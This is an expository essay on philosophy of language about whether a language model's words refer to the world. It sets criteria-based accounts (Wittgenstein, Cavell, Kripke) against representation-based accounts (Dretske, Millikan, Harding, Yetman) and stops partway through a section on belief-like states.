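# Criteria and representations: two accounts of how a language model's words can be about the world

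## What has to be explained when a model says something about the world

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether the sentences it produces are about anything, as a neighbour's remark about the rain is about the rain. The dispute is older than these programs, and its two best-known arguments date from 1980 and 1990.

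A user asks a chatbot what tables are like, and the reply includes the sentence "a table usually has a flat top". The user asks whether that is really so, and the chatbot replies "yes, that is true". Both sentences would be unremarkable from a person, but from a program they raise three questions that are easy to confuse. Do the words mean anything, or do readers supply all the meaning themselves? What makes this use of "table" and "true" correct, when "a table usually has a flat smell" would be a mistake? And what entitles the user to rely on the answer?

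Ordinary cases show that these are separate questions. A notorious gossip's sentences have a clear meaning, but nobody should rely on them. A good thermometer is worth relying on, although it has no command of language. A wild guess may turn out correct, but that doesn't entitle anyone to act on it. With language models, the difference between being correct and being reliable matters in practice. Millière and Buckner (2026), in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that a model can answer a test question correctly because the question appeared in its training text, or because some superficial pattern in the wording happens to go with the right answer. They add that failures can mislead too, since something unrelated to the ability under test may cause them. The remark about flat tops presumably appears in some form in many documents, so a model's producing it is weak evidence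 of anything beyond recall.

### How a language model learns to produce such sentences

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Developers train the network on a task rather than writing rules about tables into it. Over millions or billions of examples, they measure its error, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

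The first task is prediction. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, and for each position the network computes how probable every possible next token is, given all the tokens before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Training on ordinary English makes "top" more probable after "a table usually has a flat" and makes "engine" less probable. To generate text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer string.

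Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then adjusts the list based on the surrounding tokens, so "table" should end up with different numbers in a sentence about furniture than in one about statistics. The list that a layer computes for an input is called an activation. Anyone who claims that a model has an inner state standing for tables has to find that state in the activations.

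Training on prediction alone produces a base model, which continues text well but answers questions badly. Developers therefore train it further, a process called post-training. They first show it prompts paired with good responses, so that it learns the form of a conversation. People then rank alternative responses, and more training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers then train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps before answering, commonly using tasks such as mathematics and programming because a program can check the results.

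In the sentence about the table, "top" counts as the right answer during prediction because it was the next word in the document, whether or not tables have flat tops. A person who ranks two answers, by contrast, has seen tables and can mark down the answer that gets them wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, base much of their case on models trained with such rankings, and conclude that some of them can have internal states that are about the world.

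The fact that a model was first trained to predict tokens does not show that predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner call the opposite inference the redescription fallacy. That inference ignores the later training and mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. I think most readers would grant that they are right, but rejecting this argument against meaningful output does not give us a reason to think the output is meaningful.

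### Models that do more than read

A text-only system is a model trained only on written language, with no images, sensors or actions. Vision-language models also learn from pictures. One common method trains the model to match pictures with their captions, so it encodes a photograph of a table and the words "a wooden table" as nearby vectors in one space. Agents can also act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that calls the model in a loop, carries out the tool commands in the model's output (such as a web search or a piece of program code) and feeds the results back in.

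Leading deployed models are no longer text-only. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists examples of what general-purpose systems do, including producing text, images, video and audio and performing actions on a computer. The term "LLM" (large language model) is now used more broadly too, and van Duijn and colleagues apply it to systems that process images and tool commands.

Models trained only on text are still worth asking about, even though the leading developers have moved beyond them, mainly because they test whether text can be enough in principle. If training on text can make a word be about tables, then cameras and tools are useful extras and the explanation lies elsewhere. If it never can, we need to explain exactly what a camera adds. That is hard, because a camera attached to a computer delivers numbers, and the model was already full of numbers. Coelho Mollo and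 Millière hold that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's states to be about the world. The philosopher John Searle, who thinks that no program could understand anything merely by running, agrees with them at least that a camera and motors would not settle the matter. Words like "true" are another reason to study text-only models. A photograph can show a table, but no photograph shows what all true statements have in common, so for such a word even a model with cameras must depend heavily on what people have written.

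### What "grounding" means

The missing link is usually called grounding, which here means whatever makes a word or an internal state be about something in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this referential grounding. The word "Paris" has it because it refers to the city, and a map of Paris arguably has it too.

Besides the connection between a word and what it is about, "grounding" can mean four other things. In cognitive psychology, a word is grounded when the speaker's concept is linked to sensory and motor representations, as "football" is to the look of a pitch and the feel of a kick. In linguistics, grounding can be the connection between one word and others, as when a learner picks up "bachelor" through "unmarried" and "male". Students of conversation use the term for what two speakers do to make sure they have understood each other. Engineers often mean that a system draws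 on a store of facts, as the medical program MYCIN did in the 1970s when it searched a base of rules about blood infections. A company that advertises a chatbot as "grounded in your documents" is using the word in this last sense. The claim may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether the words the chatbot reproduces from those documents are about anything.

The distinction matters most for the sensory sense, because people tend to look there for the answer. Suppose a system ties its word "table" to a stored image of a table. It has then tied one of its representations to another, and we still have to explain what makes the image an image of tables rather than a pattern of light and dark. Resemblance might explain it, but then, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, the grounding comes from the resemblance rather than from the tie between word and image.

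### The dictionary and the room

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked how symbols that a program manipulates purely by their shape, according to explicit rules, could mean anything to the program itself, as opposed to the people who read them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more Chinese characters and the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. This is very difficult for a person who already speaks another language, though codebreakers have managed comparable feats by relying on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone with no first language, which he took to be the program's situation. He proposed building up meaning from the senses. The system would form analogue copies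 of what reaches its sensors, then learn to pick out the features that reliably distinguish, for instance, horses from everything one might confuse with a horse. The names of such categories would be the elementary symbols, and the system could use them to define further words in sentences of the form "an X is a Y that is Z".

Searle's argument came ten years earlier and is about understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to the ones he receives. He gets so good at following them that people outside cannot distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still does not understand a word. Since he does everything that a computer running the program would do, Searle concludes that running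 a program is never by itself enough for understanding. One reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. Another reply puts the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers that the man might, without knowing it, be receiving some characters from the camera and sending out others that move the legs, and that he would still be matching shapes to shapes.

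Harnad presents Searle's Chinese room as an example of his own problem, but the two arguments differ in what they would prove about a modern language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that Harnad's target was rule-based symbol manipulation, and that he hoped neural networks would be the part of the system that learned to pick out horses. A text-only language model is a neural network, but it lacks the sensory input that Harnad wanted the network to work on. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think that an analogous problem arises for it, with vectors in place of symbols. (The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller later retold the problem with an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable.) Searle's argument is broader because it applies to anything that works only by running a program, whatever the program's design.

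The Chinese room argument also proves less about words than people sometimes think. Even if the man in the room understands nothing, the slips of paper he passes out still carry Chinese sentences, and the readers outside are right to take a sentence about hamburgers to be about hamburgers. Searle would say that the sentences get their meaning entirely from the programmers and the readers. That may be true, but it is a claim about where the meaning comes from, and the man's ignorance does not establish it. Unlike a parrot, the chatbot was answering a follow-up question when it said "yes, that is true", so an account of its reply has to say whether the words were about tables as well as whether anything understood them.

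### Two families of accounts

Explanations of how a language model's words can be about the world fall roughly into two families. The names used here are descriptive, and neither family is an established school.

According to criteria-based accounts, a word is grounded by its place in a practice with shared standards of correct use, and "table" is about tables because speakers apply it, withhold it and correct one another on grounds open to everyone. To find out whether a model's "table" is about tables, one would examine how the model's use of the word relates to that practice.

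Representation-based accounts hold that a speaker's word is grounded by an internal state that stands for the thing the word is about. For the word "table", this is a state that carries information about tables, that the speaker uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong. Researchers can investigate whether a model has such states by experimenting on its activations, for example with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property of the input from the activations.

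The two accounts conflict in places, but they may also answer different questions. In *Concepts in the Semantic Triangle*, a chapter about human concepts, the psychologist Hampton (2015) distinguishes what a word refers to, how people appropriately use it, and what a given person has in mind when using it. He places the three at the corners of a triangle adapted from Charles Ogden and Ivor Richards's *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923).

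His example of how they can differ is the snake. Many people who have never touched a snake believe that snakes are slimy. If "snake" meant whatever such a person has in mind, "snakes are slimy" would be true when that person said it, and a zookeeper who said that snakes are dry would be talking about something else. If everybody in a community held the belief, the word would refer to nothing there, since there are no slimy snakes. It is more plausible that the word refers to the actual animals and that the believers are mistaken about them. So what a speaker has in mind does not by itself determine what a word refers to. Accepted usage may not determine it either. Hampton quotes the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who defines the whale as a spouting fish with a horizontal tail. People who knew whales from commercial fishing naturally classed them with fish, and biologists later classified them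 as mammals. One can describe this as the correction of an error or as a change in what "fish" means, and philosophers have defended more than one view.

When applied to the chatbot, the division lets both families of accounts be right about something. One person says that "a table usually has a flat top" is correct because it meets the standards by which English speakers use "table". Another says that the model produced the sentence because one of its internal states carries information about tables. These claims are compatible, but neither is enough for the user to decide whether to rely on the answer. The user also needs evidence of how often, and under what conditions, the model gets such things right.

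The two accounts conflict when both are taken as explanations of reference. A model might use "table" correctly in every conversation although no state inside it stands for tables. On a criteria-based account, its word can still be about tables, as long as the model counts as taking part in the practice, but on a representation-based account it cannot. Another model might have an internal state that responds only to talk of tables and shapes its output accordingly, yet keep calling chairs "tables". On a representation-based account, this model has a grounded state that stands for tables, but on a criteria-based account it has not learned the word.

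## Criteria: the public standards by which a word is applied

On a criteria-based account, a model that keeps calling chairs "tables" has not learned the word "table", whatever is going on inside it. This assumes that there are standards for applying the word and that the model breaks them. Competent speakers can rarely state these standards, but they notice at once when someone goes wrong. Most philosophers who have tried to describe the standards have started from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later notion of a criterion.

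### Criterion and symptom

Wittgenstein explains criteria most directly in the Blue Book, notes he dictated to his students in Cambridge in 1933–34. His example is angina, in the old sense of a throat infection. Suppose medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, and someone asks a doctor how she knows that a patient has it. If she replies that she found the bacillus in his blood, she has given the criterion, since "anyone with this bacillus has angina" more or less repeats the definition. If she replies that his throat is inflamed, she has given a symptom. We know only from experience that inflamed throats and the bacillus go together, so "anyone with an inflamed throat has angina" is a hypothesis that the next patient could refute.

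Hertzberg's *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices* gives an example from football. The criterion of a goal is that the ball crosses the line while in play, and the referee goes by this criterion. Somebody outside the stadium can tell from the roar of the crowd that the home team has scored, but the roar is not part of what "goal" means.

For most words, the line between criteria and symptoms is less clear. Wittgenstein remarks that doctors use the names of diseases without deciding which signs are criteria and which are symptoms, and he sees no great harm in it. Criteria also change over time. A stopped heart used to be the criterion of death, as Hertzberg notes, but the law in some countries now uses loss of brain function instead.

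In his posthumous *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein warns that this movement between criteria and symptoms can make it look as if there were only symptoms (§354). We learn from experience that rain comes when the barometer falls. We don't learn in the same way that it is raining when we feel wet and cold and see the drops, because nobody ever compared rain with its look and feel and found that the two usually coincide. Our senses can deceive us about rain, but Wittgenstein answers that the deceptive experience is still a false appearance of rain in particular, and that this is a matter of definition.

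Wittgenstein's best-known remark about criteria is that "an 'inner process' stands in need of outward criteria" (§580). A child who has hurt himself cries, and adults teach him exclamations, and later sentences, to use in place of crying (§244). If pain had no outward expression, they couldn't teach him the word or correct his use of it. Wittgenstein denies that "pain" therefore means crying. The child who says "it hurts" is expressing his pain in a new way, not describing his tears.

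To share a language, speakers must agree on definitions and also, by and large, in the judgments they make (§242). If everyone in a village accepted that a metre has a hundred centimetres but got a different result each time they measured the same table, we would hesitate to call what they did measuring. For Wittgenstein, people agree in the language they use, and what they say in it may still be true or false, so majority opinion does not decide what is true (§241).

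The word "criterion" is less central to the *Investigations* than this might suggest. Hertzberg finds it in 41 of more than a thousand remarks, and in 39 of those the criteria are for something about a person, such as whether he is in pain, has understood or is really reading. In about half of them Wittgenstein only asks what the criterion would be. Speaking of the criteria for "table" therefore extends the notion beyond the cases he mainly considered, although the remark about rain suggests he would not have objected.

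### Grounds that further facts can defeat

A woman holds her cheek, groans, and winces when she drinks something cold. These behaviours are criteria for saying that she has toothache. They are not sufficient, since an actress with perfect teeth can do all three, or necessary, since a stoical patient may do none. They also do not define the word, since someone who tells the dentist that she has toothache is not telling him that she is holding her cheek.

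Criteria also differ from ordinary inductive evidence. In the Blue Book, Wittgenstein imagines that a red patch appears on people's cheeks whenever they have toothache. If someone asks him why he treats the patch as a sign of toothache, he can reply that it has always coincided with the familiar behaviour. If the questioner then asks why he treats that behaviour as a sign of toothache, he has no further correlation to offer. His justification ends with the fact that people learned the word in connection with that behaviour.

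The criteria for a word need not be a single feature shared by everything the word applies to. Board games, card games, ball games and a child's throwing a ball against a wall resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. Nobody has drawn a boundary around "game", but people use the word without trouble (§§66–68). "Table" seems to work like this too. A dining table, a billiard table, an operating table and a flap hinged to a caravan wall have no obvious common feature that sets them apart from all stools and shelves.

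On the usual reading, criteria are defeasible, meaning that they can be met even when the word does not apply. A speaker who learns more may therefore have to withdraw a claim she was right to make. A theatre visitor who sees actors seated round what looks like a laid table has good grounds for calling it a table. When he goes up on stage and finds that it is painted card and would fold under a plate, he will probably take the word back or say "stage table" instead.

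### Do satisfied criteria give knowledge?

Philosophers have disagreed about how strongly a criterion supports applying a word. Norman Malcolm, whose 1954 review of the *Investigations* brought the notion to prominence, held that a satisfied criterion puts the matter beyond question, because we learned the word in cases of the same kind. He granted that no description of a man's behaviour logically entails that he is in pain, since the man may be rehearsing a play, but he thought that in the right surroundings the behaviour settles whether he is. In a 1959 paper, Rogers Albritton proposed a weaker link, on which a man's behaviour cannot entail that he has toothache but can entail that anyone who knows of the behaviour is justified in saying so. Gordon Baker went furthest, proposing in 1974 to rebuild the theory of meaning on criteria, so that the meaning of a sentence would lie in the grounds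 that justify asserting it (its assertion conditions) instead of in what would make it true (its truth conditions). Hertzberg records that Baker hailed the notion as the start of a revolution, but that Baker's essays of the 1990s hardly mention it.

Wright (1984), in *Second Thoughts about Criteria*, sets out what the orthodox reading of criteria had come to require. On that reading, criteria are public, and a claim usually has several. Recognising that they hold can give a person knowledge that is secure against sceptical doubt. They are necessarily good evidence for the claim, and so fix what it means. But further information can always defeat them, and Wright suspects that if this is so, they can neither give such knowledge nor fix the claim's meaning.

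John McDowell pressed the difficulty about knowledge in a 1982 lecture, "Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge". Suppose that Ann and Ben each watch a different man groan and hold his cheek. The same criteria for toothache hold in both cases, but Ann's man has toothache and Ben's is pretending. Ben can't know that his man has toothache, because the man doesn't have it. If the criteria are all they have to go on, Ann is no better placed than Ben. She cannot rule out that her man is pretending too, so it is hard to see how she could know that he has toothache. McDowell proposes instead that the pretender only makes it seem that the criteria hold, so Ben is mistaken in thinking that he sees pain in the man's behaviour, while Ann does see it.

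This preserves the knowledge by giving up defeasibility, and not everyone accepts it. *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge* argues that McDowell's answer to the sceptic works only together with epistemological disjunctivism, roughly the view that Ann has better grounds than Ben even though neither could tell the two situations apart. That view appears to conflict with the belief that genuine and illusory experiences are indistinguishable, which is the starting point of McDowell's answer.

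A defender of defeasible criteria might say that knowledge-claims follow the same convention as assertions, so that anyone entitled by the criteria to say "he has toothache" is also entitled to say "I know he has". Wright replies that a convention can be foolish. If people agreed to treat early snowdrops as grounds for predicting a dry March, their agreement would be little better than a superstition. He adds that people who assert something are committed to expecting that they won't have to take it back. A chess player, by contrast, may advance a bishop while expecting to have to retreat it. The convention does not show that it is reasonable for speakers to expect their assertions to stand.

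The other half of Wright's worry concerns meaning. Jones sits miserably in the dentist's waiting room and shows every sign of toothache. But if a great many people have been faking toothache to get out of compulsory games, his behaviour no longer makes it safe to conclude that he has toothache, even though nobody has particular grounds to suspect him. So whether the behaviour is good evidence depends on how often people fake, which is a fact about the world that could have been different. If so, it cannot be part of the meaning of "toothache" that the behaviour is good evidence.

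Wright himself nevertheless restates an argument that some grounds must count by convention. If every ground for calling something a table needed support from experience, people would have to observe that the ground goes together with circumstances in which they were already justified in calling something a table. Those circumstances would need the same kind of support, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin to apply the word correctly. The regress stops only if some grounds count in favour of applying the word without needing support from experience.

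The two arguments can be reconciled by a weaker view of criteria, on which criteria are part of a word's meaning but we have to look at the world to find out how reliable they are on a given occasion. A person who saw no connection between groaning and pain would not understand "pain", even during an epidemic of faking, and the fakers rely on that connection. The epidemic changes only how far an observer should trust the groans.

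### Goldfinches, tables and a vanishing chair

Stanley Cavell reached a similar position by a different method in *The Claim of Reason* (1979). *Cavell, Stanley (1926–)* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) describes his view as unorthodox, though he shares the orthodox view that criteria fix a word's grammar, meaning its connections with other words and with the occasions for using it. Cavell developed his view partly by comparing Wittgenstein with J. L. Austin. Affeldt observes that Austin's account of how criteria work in judgment was only implicit and that Cavell had to adapt it.

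In his 1946 paper "Other Minds", Austin gives the example of someone who says that a bird in the garden is a goldfinch and, when asked how he knows, mentions its red head. If another kind of bird also has a red head, that answer is not good enough, and he must mention something else, such as the markings round the eye. Criteria of this sort distinguish one kind of thing from similar kinds. A person who does not know them is missing information that a bird book can supply.

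Few people could list marks that separate tables from desks, counters and benches, but speakers know what counts as sitting at a table, laying it, clearing it, or putting something on it or under it. Wittgenstein makes the same point about chairs in the Blue Book, where he says it is part of the grammar of "chair" that this is what we call "to sit on a chair". Someone who knew none of this could memorise "flat top, usually four legs" and still not know what sort of thing to pick out. Cavell calls these Wittgenstein's criteria, to distinguish them from Austin's, and says they show what it is for anything to be an object of that sort.

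Cavell claims that criteria settle which concept applies but never establish that the thing exists. A man who feigns toothache displays the criteria of toothache, which is why we say that he is feigning toothache and not hunger. Likewise, criteria settle that a hallucination is of a table, even though no table is there. If Cavell is right, Malcolm and his critics were both demanding that criteria answer the sceptic, which no criteria could do.

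In §80 of the *Philosophical Investigations* Wittgenstein describes a case that our criteria do not settle. Someone sees a chair and goes to fetch it, but it disappears, so he concludes that it was an illusion. A few moments later it is back and he can touch it, so he concludes that the disappearance was the illusion. Then it vanishes again, or seems to. Wittgenstein asks whether we have rules for deciding if "chair" may include this kind of thing, and whether the lack of them means that we attach no real meaning to the word. We have no such rules, and we have never missed them. Austin makes a similar point about a goldfinch that has passed every test and then explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. We would not say that we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch, because we would not know what to say.

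The same holds for "table". Speakers can use the word well without having decided whether something that vanishes and reappears counts as a table. So an account of correct use can require a speaker, human or artificial, to get the ordinary cases right and to recognize strange cases as strange, but it should not require an answer for every conceivable case.

### Kripke's puzzle about addition

If no rule covers every case, it becomes unclear what makes a new application of a word right or wrong. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) Saul Kripke turned this into a puzzle about arithmetic. Imagine someone who has added many numbers in her life, all of them smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus and writes as ⊕:

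x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

Her past answers don't settle it, since they are the same on either supposition. She may recall learning a rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, combining them and counting the total, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" as he reinterpreted "plus". She may say that she is disposed to answer 125. Kripke replies that her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, and that she is also disposed to make mistakes. His main objection is that a disposition is a fact about what she will say, while the puzzle is about what she ought to say to be faithful to what she meant. An adding machine doesn't settle it either, because a real machine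 has finitely many parts and sometimes breaks down, and calling one of its outputs a malfunction already assumes which function it was meant to compute.

Kripke gives a version for "table". Perhaps a speaker has always used "table" to mean *tabair*, which is any table not found at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or any chair found there. If she has never used the word there, all her past uses fit both meanings.

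Kripke reads Wittgenstein as conceding that no fact about a speaker, taken in isolation, makes it true that she means addition by "plus". Instead, the sentence "she means addition by 'plus'" has assertibility conditions, which are circumstances in which other people may properly say it, and saying it has a use in their lives. They may say it when her answers agree with theirs often enough and her failures look like slips that she would let them correct. If she answers 5 to 68 + 57 and stands by it, they stop saying it and stop trusting her to count out change. Kripke's claim is about when speakers are entitled to credit one another with a meaning, and it relies on Wittgenstein's observation that mathematicians do not come to blows over whether somebody has followed a rule (§240). He does not claim that the community's agreement makes 125 the right answer, since a whole community can miscalculate.

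If the puzzle is sound, it threatens any account that places meaning in an inner state. Suppose researchers find a state in a language model that has been active whenever the text was about tables. The sceptic will point out that it has also been active whenever the text was about tabairs. Looking further inside does not obviously help, because anything else the researchers find will also have a finite history. Wittgenstein raises a related difficulty in the *Investigations* about a man who writes "S" in a diary each time he has a certain private sensation (§258). The man has only his own impression that the sensation is the same, so whatever seems right to him will be right, and then there is no sense in talking of "right" at all. Nor does it help him to check one memory against another, which Wittgenstein compares to buying several copies of the same newspaper to make sure its report is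 true (§265).

The diary argument applies only partly to language models. Its target is a state that only the speaker can check, whereas anyone with access to the network can record a model's activations and compare them with the text it was processing. Some followers of Wittgenstein object on another ground. The thesis *Wittgenstein, Criteria and the Ineffability of Consciousness* explains that Peter Hacker and Maxwell Bennett take behavioural criteria to be part of the meaning of words such as "believes" and "perceives", and hold that only a whole animal can display the behaviour. They conclude that it makes no sense to say that a brain believes something, and they would presumably say the same of a layer in a network. But they allow technical uses of such words with rules of their own, and researchers who say that an activation "represents" tables may be using the word in this way.

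The main reply to Kripke is that an inner state can have a standard of correctness if it has a function. A heart that stops pumping has gone wrong, whatever anyone thinks about it, because hearts exist today thanks to earlier hearts that pumped. Ruth Millikan has argued that meanings can get their standards in the same way. If a state was useful in the past because it tracked tables, it is mistaken when a chair sets it off. The Eiffel Tower played no part in that usefulness, so the history supports taking the state to be about tables rather than tabairs. Critics reasonably doubt that such histories always pick out one function where many would fit. But Kripke's communal answer has a similar weakness, because the community has also done only finitely many sums, and the sceptic can ask whether *they* all meant quus. Kripke could answer that he never offered the community's behaviour as the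 missing fact. That is consistent, but it leaves the criteria-based account without an explanation of what makes 125 correct, and a philosopher such as Robert Brandom, who derives meaning from what speakers hold one another to, has to supply one. Since the puzzle is a problem for both families of accounts, I would not count it in favour of criteria.

### When the accepted criteria are wrong

Hilary Putnam and Kripke also attacked criteria, by arguing that everybody's accepted grounds for using a word could be mistaken. People once recognised gold by its yellow colour, softness and weight, but iron pyrites can look like gold without being gold. Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that we might also discover that gold is blue and has only looked yellow because of some peculiarity of the air. We would then say that gold had turned out to be blue, not that there was no gold. Putnam imagined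 finding out that cats have always been robots controlled from Mars, and thought we should then say that cats had turned out not to be animals. If that is right, "cat" refers to those creatures, whatever they are, and the criteria by which people recognised them did not determine what the word was about. Such views are called externalist, because they hold that speakers' surroundings help to determine what their words mean.

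A defender of criteria can answer that the criteria changed. Wittgenstein himself remarks in the *Investigations* (§79) that scientists may tomorrow define a phenomenon by something that today only accompanies it. On this view, chemists gave "gold" a new criterion when they began to define it by atomic number, much as the law did with "death". This fits "death" fairly well but "gold" badly, because it implies that a medieval merchant who sold pyrites as gold was speaking truly, in his own sense of the word, if the pyrites passed every test of his day. Most people would say that he was wrong and had no means of finding out. For words like "gold", the defender does better to admit that speakers intend the word to apply to whatever has the same nature as the samples, and that this intention is part of the shared practice.

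"Table" is harder for the externalist to explain than "gold". Samples of gold share an inner structure that explains their colour and weight, but an oak table and a steel one share no hidden structure for scientists to discover. Putnam nevertheless thought that his argument extended to artefacts. He suggested that we might cut open pencils and find nerves and other organs, and that we would then say pencils had turned out to be organisms. Stephen Schwartz objected in 1978 that we would have learned something surprising about the pencils we had cut open but nothing about what it takes to be a pencil. If a factory then made ordinary sticks of wood and graphite for writing with, those would be pencils too.

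Tyler Burge described a man who uses "sofa" as everyone does but comes to suspect that sofas are really works of art or religious objects, not things made for sitting on. The man is almost certainly mistaken, but he seems to be mistaken about sofas, and others can argue with him and suggest ways to test his theory. So even for furniture, someone can challenge the accepted account of what a thing is for and still mean the same thing by the word. Archaeologists have similar disputes when they argue over whether a stone slab was a table or an altar. But it is much harder to describe a discovery that would show that the slabs and boards people eat at every day were never tables.

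## Representations: internal states that stand for something

Two speakers can apply "table" to the same things and accept the same corrections even though quite different internal processes produce their answers. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates this with a driver called Maha. She is on her usual route home when her partner phones and asks her to fetch the children from school. She has never driven to the school from there, but she arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head, tried every road in turn, or turned right at every junction in a town where that happens to lead to the school. We can't tell which she did just from the fact that she arrived. Representation-based accounts say that the difference matters, because something like the map makes a speaker's word about tables.

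### More than a correlation

To represent tables, an inner state must carry information about them, the system must use it for that reason, and it must be capable of being wrong. The first requirement is easy to meet. "Information" here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. Suppose that half of the texts fed to a network mention tables, and that one unit in the network switches on for exactly those texts. Our uncertainty about whether the unit is on is 1 bit before we see the text and 0 afterward, so the unit carries 1 bit of information about mentions of tables. If it switched on at random, regardless of the text, it would carry no information about them.

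Most things correlate slightly with most other things, so if carrying information were enough for representation, nearly everything would represent nearly everything else. The formula is also symmetric, so a mention of tables carries as much information about the unit as the unit carries about the mention, but nobody thinks the text represents the unit.

The requirement of use removes most of these cases. As Yetman points out, a paper map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the printing factory. A driver who steers by the map relies only on the information about the streets, so for her the map represents the streets and not the ink. If she used it only to soak up spilled milk, it would not represent the streets for her either. Engineers are often less strict and call any list of numbers between a network's input and its output a "representation".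 The philosopher William Ramsey has complained that this makes the word meaningless.

The word "feature" causes a related confusion, because engineers use it both for a pattern inside the network and for what the pattern is about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the philosophers' terms "vehicle" and "content". The vehicle is the inner pattern, such as a direction in activation space, and the content is what it represents, such as tables. Experiments on networks are mostly good at finding vehicles, but saying what a vehicle's content is, and why, requires a theory.

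### What gives a state its content

Fred Dretske's account of representation combines information with learning. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, explains the idea with an animal whose brain reliably enters a certain state when nutritious fruit hangs overhead. Reaching up at those moments gets the animal fed, so over time the state comes to trigger the reaching. On Dretske's account, the state then represents fruit, because it came to trigger the reaching by indicating fruit. If a plastic pear later triggers the state, the state misrepresents the pear as fruit.

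Ruth Millikan holds that what a state represents depends on its function, and that its function depends on what it was selected for. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein give an example from Karen Neander, who holds a similar view. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with this state caught more flies. Neander concludes that the state represents small, dark, moving objects. Millikan would say that it represents food, because snapping at these objects helped the toads only when the objects were food.

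On a third kind of theory, what a state stands for depends on its role among other states. A state means "and" if it takes a thinker from "it is raining" and "it is cold" to "it is raining and it is cold", and from the combined thought back to each half. Similarly, a state would stand for tables partly because it leads to the thought that there is somewhere to put the plates. This kind of theory shares a difficulty with structural theories: different things can have the same pattern of relations, so the pattern may not determine which of them the states are about.

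All three theories allow that language models could have representations. Grzankowski contrasts the hungry animal with a thermostat, whose metal strip stands for temperature because an engineer installed it to do that job. Nobody assigned jobs to the individual activations of a language model. If they have content, they acquired it in training, as the animal's state did through learning, and this weakens Searle's suggestion that all the meaning must come from programmers and readers. Goldstein and Levinstein also compare training to natural selection, because training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. They doubt it matters to the theory that weights, unlike genes, do not change at random.

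The toad's problem also arises for language models, however. A state that reduced prediction error because it tracked tables also reduced it because it tracked passages about tables. Its history of successful prediction therefore does not obviously show that it represents tables rather than those passages.

### Conditions for language models

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed testable conditions for when a language model's activations represent a property of its input, such as whether a noun is plural. In Yetman's summary, the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task such as predicting the next word, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. For example, activations that marked "sheep" as singular in "those sheep" would misrepresent the noun's number.

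Yetman agrees with much of this but objects to tying representation to a task. A driver's map of Toronto should help to explain how she gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and how she makes any other trip in the city. Under Harding's conditions, we would have to decide what the map represents separately for each trip. Yetman grants that this suits Harding's purpose of designing tests, but thinks it makes a poor general account of representation. The objection seems right for words too, since "table" means the same thing whether it is used in answering a question or in writing a story.

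Yetman also rejects the condition about misrepresentation. Harding includes it because correct representation is supposed to explain success, and misrepresentation is supposed to explain failure. Yetman replies that a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will fail every time, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well as long as she stays on them. Yetman also considers knowledge a counterexample, because it represents the world and cannot be false.

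These cases show that failure can have causes other than a false representation, but Harding's condition requires only that the representation *could* be false, and both maps could be. The point about knowledge doesn't undermine the condition either, because although we call a belief knowledge only if it is true, the same belief might have been false if the world had been different. The condition is worth keeping because a state that could not be wrong about tables would not help explain how someone can misapply the word "table".

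Yetman replaces Harding's list with four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a thing, without claiming that they are necessary. The conditions are that the state carries information about the thing, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour towards the thing that withstands small changes in circumstances, and the state helps cause that behaviour.

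### Standards for states that resemble beliefs

A model can have a state that stands for tables without having a view about them. To have something like the belief that tables usually have flat tops, it would need a state that marks that sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for such states, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

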